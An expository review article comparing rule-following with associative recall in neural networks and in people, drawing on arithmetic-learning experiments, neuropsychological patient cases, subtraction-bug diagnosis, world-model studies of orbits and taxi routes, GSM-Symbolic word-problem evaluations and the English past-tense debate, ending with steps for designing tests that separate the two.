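*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the distance between digits is a problem of layout, not of multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of the calculation involves only neighbouring squares. A network with 321 weights learned the step from numbers of two to six binary digits and applied it repeatedly. It made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on longer numbers.

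Wei's network started from a grid that already held the products of the digits in useful places, and its training data gave the correct next state for every step. His result shows that a network can learn to gather the products and carry at any tested length, but not that one can discover long multiplication from finished answers.

Papazov and colleagues also trained on individual steps, using the same kind of network that learned addition on squared paper. After training on 10,000 worked examples with numbers of at most five digits, some of their networks passed every test of decimal multiplication up to 1,000 digits. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took about 15 million steps, all correct. The researchers also extracted a table of rules for multiplication, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the proof that these rules work for numbers of any length.

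One reason for using worked examples is E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem that no single learning method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, however many examples it gets. Worked examples remove this obstacle because they also show each action. The theorem concerns a method that must work for every computable function, so it does not rule out learning multiplication from examples that show only the factors and their product.

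## Do people show the same split between remembered answers and understood rules?

People show this split, though their knowledge of arithmetic has more than two parts. Most adults remember the answers to many single-digit problems, use a procedure to solve longer ones, and have some idea of why the procedure works. Brain damage can destroy one of these abilities and leave another largely intact.

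*Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline in a patient* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes number facts, arithmetic procedures and conceptual knowledge. Facts are answers learned by rote, such as 2 × 4 = 8. Procedures are sequences of steps, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. Conceptual knowledge is understanding the operations and their laws, such as that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. A store of facts alone is an associative model. A semantic model needs a procedure, but a person can carry one out correctly without knowing why it works.

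### Errors in the times tables

Adults' mistakes in single-digit multiplication suggest that they recall the answers from memory. Christianson and Becker's *A Model for Associative Multiplication* breaks down healthy adults' errors as follows, with examples for 4 × 7 = 28.

| Wrong answer | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right if one of the two numbers were different | 21, which is 3 × 7 | 66.4 percent |
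| Within 10 percent of the right answer | 29 | 20.0 percent |
| Not in the times tables | 17 | 6.7 percent |
| Right if both numbers were different | 25, which is 5 × 5 | 3.9 percent |
| Right for another operation | 11, which is 4 + 7 | 3.0 percent |

Two thirds of the errors are correct answers to a neighbouring problem. This doesn't prove that people retrieve answers from memory, because someone who worked out 4 × 7 by counting up in sevens and stopped a step early would also say 21. But adults answer a problem like 7 × 8 in about a second (Dallaway, 1994, *Dynamics of Arithmetic*), which leaves little time for repeated addition.

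A noisy lookup table can produce this pattern. Christianson and Becker trained a small network on 32 multiplication problems and gave it exactly as many internal units as problems, to make it behave like a table. Neighbouring digits had overlapping codes, and random noise corrupted some of the input. At the stage of training that best matched human errors, the network made 85 mistakes in 320 trials. Of these, 65.9 percent were correct answers to a problem that differed by one number, and 20.0 percent were other near misses. The proportions were similar after shorter and longer training. Unlike people, the network never added instead of multiplying, since it had learned only multiplication.

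People seem to use a single rule for multiplying by zero and to remember every other product in the times tables as a separate fact. Dallaway points out that people answer 0 × N very quickly, and that their typical mistake is to give N instead of 0. Patients with brain damage can relearn all the zero problems from just two examples, but this doesn't work for the other problems.

How much adults rely on memory varies with the operation and the person. *Semantische Repräsentation, obligatorische Aktivierung und verbale Produktion arithmetischer Fakten* (Domahs, 2006) collects estimates from several studies. Adults retrieved the answers to about 45 percent of simple divisions, an average of 71 percent of simple additions and 77 to 100 percent of simple multiplications. In one study of addition, two of the sixteen participants said they had retrieved every answer, and three said they had retrieved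 fewer than half. Schooling probably accounts for some of the variation. In another study, response times suggested that Chinese participants relied almost entirely on memory and Canadian participants used a mixture of methods.

### Retrieval or very fast counting?

One account of how counted answers become remembered ones is Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model, which links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong. Each time a child gives an answer, its link to the problem gets stronger, whether or not the answer is right. The child answers from memory only if the answer's link is strong enough to meet a confidence threshold, and otherwise uses another method, such as counting.

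Suppose the link from 4 + 1 to 5 has 90 percent of the total strength for that problem, while the link from 4 + 5 to 9 has 40 percent. A child with a threshold of 50 percent would remember the first answer and count out the second. In this model, children memorize small sums sooner because they meet them more often and make fewer mistakes when counting them.

In Logan's instance theory (1988), retrieval likewise replaces step-by-step work after enough practice. In interference models, such as Campbell's, stored facts also compete with one another, and larger problems take longer because their numbers and answers overlap with those of more neighbouring problems.

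All these accounts have to explain why people take longer to add larger numbers. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in the smaller number. This would be expected if they counted up from the larger number, solving 2 + 4 as "4, 5, 6". For adults the increase was only 20 milliseconds, which Groen and Parkman considered too fast for counting. They proposed that adults nearly always retrieve the answer but count in about 5 percent of cases, which would give an average increase of 20.5 milliseconds (5 percent of 410).

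Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, argue that adults count when adding very small numbers, but so fast that they don't notice. They gave 90 adults all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each. Their main analysis covered people who said they had retrieved the answers to the smallest sums from memory. Even these people took steadily longer as the numbers got larger, when both numbers were between 1 and 4. The times for other sums of up to 10 were compatible with retrieval. Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that people move along a mental number line, and that this is fast only for up to four steps because attention can hold about four items at once.

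Uittenhove and colleagues describe another experiment in which some participants saw the arithmetic sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. Seeing the sign early made them faster at addition and subtraction, but not at multiplication. People can prepare to count before they know the numbers, but they can't retrieve a fact until they have seen both numbers.

If this theory is right, people's reports can't settle the question. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a brain-imaging study of problem size, points out that such reports do not distinguish retrieval from automatic counting. Critics of the counting theory concluded that there was no reason to give up the idea of retrieval, but Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* that the critics had reached some of their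 conclusions by leaving out relevant problems. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still describe the debate as heated.

Researchers study the change from counting to retrieval in adults by teaching them arithmetic with letters, where C + 3 = F because F comes three letters after C. One such study, *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, concluded that practice speeds up counting but does not replace it with retrieval.

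*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (*Cognitive Science*, 2026) describes a model in which both abilities develop together. For each problem, the model chooses between counting and retrieval based on the estimated time for each. Practicing a problem strengthens its link to the answer and speeds up the steps from one letter to the next, which other problems also use.

This explains why people memorize larger problems before smaller ones. If each counting step takes 300 milliseconds and retrieving a half-learned answer takes a second, counting is faster for A + 2 but retrieval is faster for A + 5. The model reproduced this order on data from adults who had practised for three weeks. It also reproduced the result of an experiment in which people who practised with alternate letters (A, C, E and so on) came to rely more on retrieval than those who practised with consecutive letters.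 At the end of learning, the model still used counting for some problems and retrieval for others.

Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023) found a similar order in children, who began retrieving answers to the largest problems first. They explain this order as a race between counting and retrieval. Both studies suggest that a person's method can change from one small sum to the next, so asking whether adults count or retrieve may be too simple.

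The dispute matters less for longer sums, where a person needs the column procedure whether she recalls 8 + 7 or counts it out.

### Patients who lost the facts

Cases of brain damage offer stronger evidence that facts and principles are separate. In 1982, Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a patient who had trouble with arithmetic after a stroke. He could explain what the operations meant and quickly give approximate answers, but he had to count or use another explicit method to get exact ones.

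Dehaene and Cohen described a more extreme case in 1991, which Domahs summarizes. Their patient, NAU, might say that 2 + 2 was 3. When shown possible answers, he rejected 9 but accepted 5. Dehaene and Cohen proposed that people have one system for exact numbers and another for approximate sizes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar split between its exact and rough paths, but this resemblance is not evidence that brains and language models share a mechanism.

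*Concepts and Facts in Calculation* (Hittmair-Delazer, Semenza and Denes, 1994) reports tests of a patient, BE, who could no longer recall the answers to single-digit multiplications and divisions. He still understood a wide range of complex arithmetical ideas, and he passed a version of Yudkowsky's regeneration test by using them to work out the answers he had lost. Someone who has forgotten 6 × 8, for example, can halve 10 × 8 to get 40 and then add another 8.

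The researchers also retrained BE over several weeks. Each fact he practised improved separately, and practice on a problem such as 6 × 3 did not fully carry over to 3 × 6. His stored facts therefore depended on the order of the numbers, although he still understood arithmetical principles well. The order-dependent errors that Yan and colleagues found in language models could likewise come from stored facts rather than a missing rule.

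### Patients who lost the meaning

Delazer and Benke reported the opposite pattern in *Arithmetic facts without meaning* (1997). Domahs explains that such patients can lose practically all their conceptual understanding of arithmetic and still keep some of the facts, including almost all the simple multiplication facts. A person in this state is close to a lookup table. She may answer 6 × 8 correctly, but if she forgets the answer, she can't work it out from principles.

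The two patterns together are much better evidence than either one alone. If every patient were like BE, facts might be more fragile than principles, and any serious damage would destroy them first; the reverse might be true if every patient were like Delazer and Benke's. Neither explanation is enough, because each kind of knowledge can survive the loss of the other, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

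Multiplication facts may survive the loss of meaning because people store them as phrases, which a person can recite without understanding. Smaczny (2025) describes the usual view that adults remember the tables in a verbal form, such as "three times seven equals twenty-one".

Cappelletti and colleagues also tested this relation between language and arithmetic by following IH, a former banker with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. In 1998 he could name only 8 percent of the pictures in one test, and in 1999 none. Yet his written addition and subtraction hardly changed.

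| Written problems with several digits | Healthy controls | IH, October 1997 to August 1998 | IH, October 1998 to February 1999 | IH, March 1999 to March 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.4 percent | 99 percent | 98.7 percent | 96 percent |
| Subtraction | 98 percent | 96 percent | 99.3 percent | 93 percent |
| Multiplication | 95 percent | 69 percent | 55 percent | 48 percent |
| Division | 95 percent | 62 percent | 66 percent | 71 percent |

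IH's multiplication deteriorated as he lost facts and steps of the usual procedure, and he developed his own methods to compensate. Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that he still understood arithmetic well even though he had lost most of his other conceptual knowledge. Understanding numbers therefore doesn't depend on a general store of meanings, at least in someone who learned arithmetic before falling ill.

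His last test, in August 2000, is harder to interpret. He got 73 percent of single-digit additions right but did not respond when asked which of two numbers was larger or which number came next. He may have remembered some sums after he stopped understanding what they meant. But he could still count dots without error, so he may instead have no longer understood those instructions.

Conclusions from single patients assume that a patient's mind is a previously normal system with one or more damaged parts, as McCloskey (1992) states explicitly. If that is true, one well-tested patient can show that two abilities are separable. But a single case can't show how common the pattern is, or whether people learn the two abilities separately. BE may have relied on facts and principles together for most of his life.

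The conclusion also depends on testing both abilities. Cappelletti and colleagues mention a patient, BBO, who had severe trouble even with products like 2 × 3. Nobody had separately tested whether BBO understood the principles, so the case is evidence that BBO lost facts, but not that understanding survived.

### Smaller from larger

*The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman with this language disorder who had great trouble with multiplication and division but could still add and subtract fairly well. In longer subtractions, she could not borrow and instead took the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, regardless of which was on top.

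Children, too, often subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 58 − 23, this gives 8 − 3 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3, so the answer is 35, which is correct. For 53 − 28, it also gives 8 − 3 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3, so the answer is 35 instead of 25.

A child who uses this method gets every problem that needs no borrowing right and every other problem wrong. The child would correctly answer about 60 percent of all possible problems with two-digit numbers in which the top number is at least as large as the bottom one, and about 34 percent of those with three-digit numbers. A teacher who saw only the score might think that the child knew how to subtract but was careless.

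The child is following a definite procedure that she can apply to numbers of any length, but it isn't subtraction. She is neither recalling stored answers nor making random slips. A system that fails to follow the right rule may therefore be following a wrong one, which is a different fault from relying on associations. More practice with the same steps will only make the child faster at getting the wrong answer, so this fault also needs a different remedy.

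### BUGGY and the choice of problems

In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described a way to identify such wrong procedures, which they called bugs, after faults in computer programs. They broke subtraction into smaller skills, such as borrowing and dealing with zeros, and wrote a correct version and several faulty versions of each. A computer could then put a faulty version into the whole procedure and work out how a child with that bug would answer any problem. They used this method to analyse about 20,000 answers from some 1,300 schoolchildren.

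Their program BUGGY turned the idea into a game for student teachers. The computer played a pupil with a hidden bug, and the players made up problems to find out what it was. To show that they had found it, they then had to predict the pupil's answers to new problems. A player who kept choosing similar problems could easily settle on a wrong diagnosis that fitted every answer so far.

The same simulations show which problems are useful for diagnosis. A problem can distinguish two bugs only if they lead to different answers, which a tester can check by running every bug on that problem. The table shows the results for four bugs.

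| Procedure | 58 − 23 | 53 − 28 | 52 − 28 | 103 − 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 35 | 25 | 24 | 58 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 35 | 35 | 36 | 142 |
| Borrows ten but takes nothing from the next column | 35 | 35 | 34 | 168 |
| Writes 0 when the top digit is too small | 35 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Changes a 0 to 9 when borrowing from it, but borrows nothing further left | 35 | 25 | 24 | 158 |

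The problem 58 − 23 cannot distinguish the procedures because they all give 35. An answer of 35 to 53 − 28 is wrong, but different mistakes can produce it. A child may take 3 from 8 in the units column, or may borrow to take 8 from 13 but forget to reduce the 5 in the tens column. Changing the problem to 52 − 28 separates these mistakes, because the first gives 36 and the second gives 34. A child who goes wrong only when borrowing from a zero would get both 53 − 28 and 52 − 28 right. The five procedures all give different answers to the last problem.

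One matching answer could be an accident, so a tester needs several problems on which the same bug would show. If a child gives 36 for 52 − 28, 142 for 103 − 45 and the predicted wrong answers to several more problems, careless slips are a very unlikely explanation. Children can also have several bugs at once, so Brown and Burton had to simulate combinations of bugs.

### Benny's rules

A pupil can do well at school while using wrong rules if the tests check only answers. In 1973, Stanley Erlwanger, a researcher in mathematics education, published interviews with Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny's school used a programme in which pupils worked through written materials at their own pace and moved on once they scored 80 percent on a test.

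Erlwanger found that Benny had invented many of his own rules. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so he wrote 2/10 as 1.2 and 5/10 as 1.5. He also got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, which didn't trouble him.

Benny answered 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. He added 3 and 4, counted one decimal place in each number and gave the answer two places. This way of placing the point works for multiplication, and he correctly answered 0.35 for 0.7 × 0.5. A test on multiplying decimals would not have shown that he also applied the rule to addition.

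A child could also reach the pass mark using a wrong rule. One who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would score 80 percent on a subtraction test if only one problem in five needed borrowing. Benny's programme checked answers against a key, and he came to think of mathematics as a collection of arbitrary rules for getting those answers. His teacher had no reason to suspect this from his marks.

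### Where wrong rules come from

Benny's addition of decimals and the bugs in subtraction look like correct steps used in the wrong place. Dallaway gives two similar examples from multiplication. One child worked out 524 × 731 column by column, as if it were an addition, multiplying 4 by 1, 2 by 3 and 5 by 7, and wrote 3,564 instead of 383,044. Another child began 76 × 4 correctly with 6 × 4 = 24 and carried the 2, but then multiplied the 7 by this 2 instead of by 4 and got 144 instead of 304.

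The psychologist Kurt VanLehn explained such bugs as repairs. A child who has learned only part of a procedure reaches a point where no rule applies, and uses a general trick to continue, such as skipping a step. VanLehn's computer program Sierra learned incomplete procedures and repaired them in this way. Dallaway considered it the best model of these errors then available.

Dallaway trained a network to choose the next action in a written calculation, such as reading a digit or moving to another column. Training began with easy additions and progressed to three-column multiplications. On problems it had not seen, the network sometimes took a step that would have been right in a similar situation, and some of the resulting errors could be compared with children's bugs. The network had no stored rules that could be faulty, and it never got stuck in a way that called for a repair. Associations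 between similar situations can therefore produce mistakes that seem to come from a definite wrong rule. Dallaway offered the network as a demonstration, not as a close match to children's errors, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right for children.

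## Does the same gap appear outside arithmetic?

Similar gaps appear outside arithmetic, but they are harder to establish because researchers must first say what the rule is. Networks have predicted planetary orbits accurately without learning to compute the forces, and have given good taxi directions without a consistent street map. The evidence from school word problems is weaker than it first seemed, and the English past tense has no single exact rule.

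### Planetary orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of attraction, which also let him solve problems unrelated to predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

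A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets don't move.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers retrained it on new tasks with very few examples. By analogy, suppose a network that can add is taught to give 3 + 4 the arbitrary label "blue". If it relies on sums, it should also tend to label 5 + 2 "blue", because both make 7. If it had stored the two problems separately, we would not expect the label to carry over.

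In the orbit study, the counterpart of the sum is the "state", which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The test, called an inductive-bias probe, has five steps:

1. Choose the rule to test for and the state it depends on.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Within a dataset, every answer is the same simple function of the state.
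3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits, and measure how similar their answers are for each pair of orbits.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were similar. If it relied on the state, its answers for two orbits should be similar whenever the oracle's are.

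With yes-or-no answers and a limited number of states, the probe comes down to two probabilities:

- respecting state = P(same answer, given the same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer, given different states)

Vafa and colleagues used this version on the board game Othello, with scores rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A transformer whose preferred move was legal 99.9 percent of the time scored only 0.70 and 0.62. They also trained networks to reconstruct the board, and the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. The networks had apparently kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the other information about the board.

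The researchers also retrained the orbit network to predict forces directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five formulas, all wrong. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

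One retrained network made all these predictions, so the changing formulas show only that no simple law described the predictions, not that the network contained five laws of gravity.

A smaller test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor results. The prompt gave a planet's positions and ten values of the force but did not say that these values were forces. The models may therefore have failed to recognize where Newton's law applied, even if they could have used it.

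### Kepler's rule or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. A simple probe could recover the coordinates from the network's token representations only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distance in Newton's law, although this one may have stored them in a form that the probe missed.

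Liu and colleagues then trained networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. Newton's law needs only the last two. If a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull and Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)².

Fitting an ellipse is easier with a longer record. The researchers used probes to see which quantities each network had computed:

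| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the short record represented forces almost perfectly, and the one with the long record represented ellipses almost perfectly. The long record also led to more accurate predictions.

This weakens the claim that a network without Newton's law has only associations, because Kepler's ellipses are also a rule. They exactly describe the orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated, since the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. Like plus and quus, Kepler's rule and Newton's agree on all the training data. But Newton's law also gives the force on a planet, which an ellipse alone does not.

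The reply has limits too. Liu and colleagues used the same strength of attraction for every orbit, whereas the stars in the original data had different masses. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, but not the strength of its star's pull. The researchers also relied on probes and did not test whether the networks could apply forces to a new task.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

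In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for a rule that is easier to check. They trained transformers on directions for trips between points in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

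On new trips, 96 to 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. Nearly every move was legal, but legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

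They therefore tested longer continuations. The first test checked whether each network allowed the same next moves after two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A true map would score 1, but the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The second test used routes that lead to different places and measured how many of the continuations that tell those places apart each network found. The shortest-route network found only 20 percent, while the random-walk network found practically all of them.

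The second result is partly due to the scoring. The researchers counted a move as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1 percent, and a network trained on shortest routes may well give a legal but pointless turn less than that. The first result is harder to attribute to scoring, because the best way to continue depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going.

The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, they got a map much closer to the real one.

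Finally, they forced the networks off course by replacing some moves with random legal ones. The table shows the share of trips that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1 percent of moves | 10 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 percent | 69 percent | 8 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 96 percent | 52 percent | 3 percent | 0 | 0 |
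| Random walks | 99 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent | 97 percent | 74 percent |

Trips in the shortest-route data averaged about 40 moves. If 1 percent of moves are replaced, only about a third of such trips will include a replacement. The network failed on nearly that many trips, so a single replaced move was probably enough to make it fail in most cases.

The training data may explain part of the trouble with detours, since shortest routes never show how to recover from a wrong turn. The network trained on random walks, which covered far more of the city's possible moves, handled detours very well. The size and shape of the network also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers on this benchmark, compared with 12 in the original small network, and reports that the extra depth improved results substantially. It also changed the test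 trips so that difficulty planning a long route would not be mistaken for a faulty map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a different training method. The 2024 results therefore describe particular networks and training routes, and do not show that a transformer can't learn a map from directions.

### School word problems

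GSM8K is a widely used set of more than 8,000 school word problems, some of which may have been in models' training data. To test whether models had learned to solve such problems or only recognized them, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The method of solution stayed the same, as it did when Yan and colleagues replaced digits with letters. *GSM-Symbolic* also included a set of problems with an added clause meant to be irrelevant.

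These are the scores of five of the 25 models they tested:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 percent | 94.9 percent | 63.1 percent |
| o1-preview | 96.0 percent | 92.7 percent | 77.4 percent |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 percent | 79.1 percent | 22.3 percent |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 percent | 80.7 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 percent | 41.4 percent | 11.2 percent |

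In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

The smaller drops, from new names and numbers, are doubtful evidence for this because a score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so any score from 72 to 88 percent would be unsurprising. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) accounted for this imprecision and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new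 versions, while one did significantly better. Taken together, the models gave weak evidence of a decline.

The new versions could also be harder to calculate. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template drew totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change alone would lower the Phi-3.5-mini model's chance of doing all three calculations correctly from 86.6 to 82.1 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the declines are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

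Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in problem difficulty. Eight models' scores changed significantly, but four of those changes were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote code and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that it had trouble with calculating rather than with working out what to calculate. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

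None of this explains the much larger drops from an irrelevant clause, which Ivanova and colleagues found to be significant for every model. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this part of the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added clauses had never been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the added clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those 117, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

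One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. A clause that passed offered a discount on purchases larger than the one in the problem. GPT-4o also did well on the 117 problems, so the result does not depend on newer models being better.

The filter may have removed difficult clauses along with ambiguous ones. A second model that checked the clauses kept 36 percent of them instead of 12 percent, though the drops were not significant on that set either. Ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One problem was to find what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and it included the detail that prices had been 10 percent lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90.

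### The English past tense

The oldest of these disputes began in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that produced the past tense of English verbs. It had a single layer of learned links from a verb's sounds to those of its past tense, with no separate rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions. During training, its errors roughly followed those of young children, who often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that explicit rules do not underlie people's knowledge of language.

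*Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, which argues for symbolic rules, reports that the network gave a wrong or ambiguous answer for 37 (43 percent) of 86 verbs it had not been trained on. In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the network for these poor results and for faults that they expected any neural network to share. They proposed that people use two systems, a rule for regular verbs and a mental dictionary for irregular ones.

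*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) reports that the design and performance of newer networks invalidate many of Pinker and Prince's objections. The newer networks' success refutes the prediction that networks must fail, but the paper deliberately leaves open whether they succeed by learning and using rules.

Invented verbs make a better test than real ones because nobody can have memorized their past tense. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) describes how researchers have used them since the 1990s to compare networks with people. But an invented verb has no official answer. The past tense of "spling" could be "splinged", by the regular rule, or "splung", by analogy with "cling" and "fling". A network or person answering "splung" is using an association. Researchers judge the networks against people's answers, so a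 successful model may have to reproduce some of these associations.

### How clearly each case defines the rule

The accusation that a system merely associates is only as clear as the rule it is supposed to lack.

| Domain | Proposed rule | How well defined it is |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes | Keep track of the intersection and take only streets that leave it | Exact for a fixed map |
| Orbits | Newton's law of gravity | Exact, but Kepler's ellipses predict the same orbits |
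| Word problems | Choose the right calculation and carry it out | Exact for the calculation, but not for which details matter |
| Past tense | Add "-ed" unless the verb is irregular | Needs a list of exceptions and leaves some new verbs open |

Taxi routes are the closest example to addition. A map shows which streets leave each intersection, and a traveller applies these local facts one move at a time, just as a person doing addition applies facts about single columns. Researchers can check every move, and they can use two routes to the same place to test exactly whether a network has kept track of its position.

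Anyone who claims that a network hasn't learned the rule for orbits has to say which rule they mean. Vafa and colleagues have good evidence that their network did not use Newton's law on new tasks, but it could still have followed Kepler's laws. With word problems, a tester can show that a model calculated wrongly, but has to defend the intended reading of the question before calling the model's choice of calculation a failure of reasoning. Fluent speakers may give different answers for an invented verb, so a tester can compare a network's answers with people's but can't mark every answer right or wrong.

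## How do you design a test that separates the two?

A tester needs inputs on which an associative model and the rule would give different answers, and controls that exclude other reasons for a wrong answer. For addition, most of this takes only pencil and paper or a short program. A tester would take the eight steps below in order.

### Step 1: Write down the rule and its range

Let a_i and b_i be the digits in column i, counted from the units, and c_i the carry coming in. The rule for column addition is then:

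- column total: T_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, with c_0 = 0
- digit to write: the last digit of T_i
- carry to pass on: c_(i+1) = 1 if T_i is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

The range is the set of inputs on which the system is judged, for example whole numbers of up to forty digits in ordinary notation. An electronic circuit for adding 32-bit numbers is always correct within its range but can't handle larger numbers, so without a stated range two testers could disagree about whether it can add. The tester should also decide whether the system may write out steps or run code, because a language model with a calculator is a different system from the same model without one.

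The test also needs a scoring rule. Bie and colleagues removed commas from each reply, took the string of digits closest to the correct sum and required an exact match. If the correct sum is 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counts as right, and "1 234" counts as wrong because of the space. Such replies may be rare, but a tester who decides how to score them after seeing the results can raise or lower the score.

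### Step 2: Write down the rival models and run them

A rival is an associative model that could plausibly produce the system's correct answers. Rivals for addition include a table of the training sums, a procedure that adds each column and ignores carries, and procedures that look ahead one, two or three columns. Each takes a few lines of code, so the tester can run them all on the planned test. If a rival passes, the test can't distinguish it from the rule.

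Shintani did this for two-digit sums. One baseline collected the local facts that appeared in the training sums and recombined them to answer new ones. A second baseline could also swap the two numbers. Shintani divided the sums into training and test sets in five ways:

| Sums kept for testing | Digit facts only | Digit facts and swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 100 percent | 100 percent |
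| Sums with units digits never paired in training | 0 | 85.0 percent |
| Sums with new combinations of tens digits and carry | 0 | 70.1 percent |
| Sums with carry chains | 0 | 0 |
| Sums that test whether order matters | 9.1 percent | 100 percent |

A network that scores 100 percent on the random fifth has done no better than the simpler baseline. The carry chains are much harder. The baselines scored zero on them because every test sum required a local fact that was missing from the training sums, not because the baselines were unable to carry. A network that fails on this split may also lack only those facts. Success is much stronger evidence of having learned the rule than a high score on random sums, because the network must have worked out facts it never saw.

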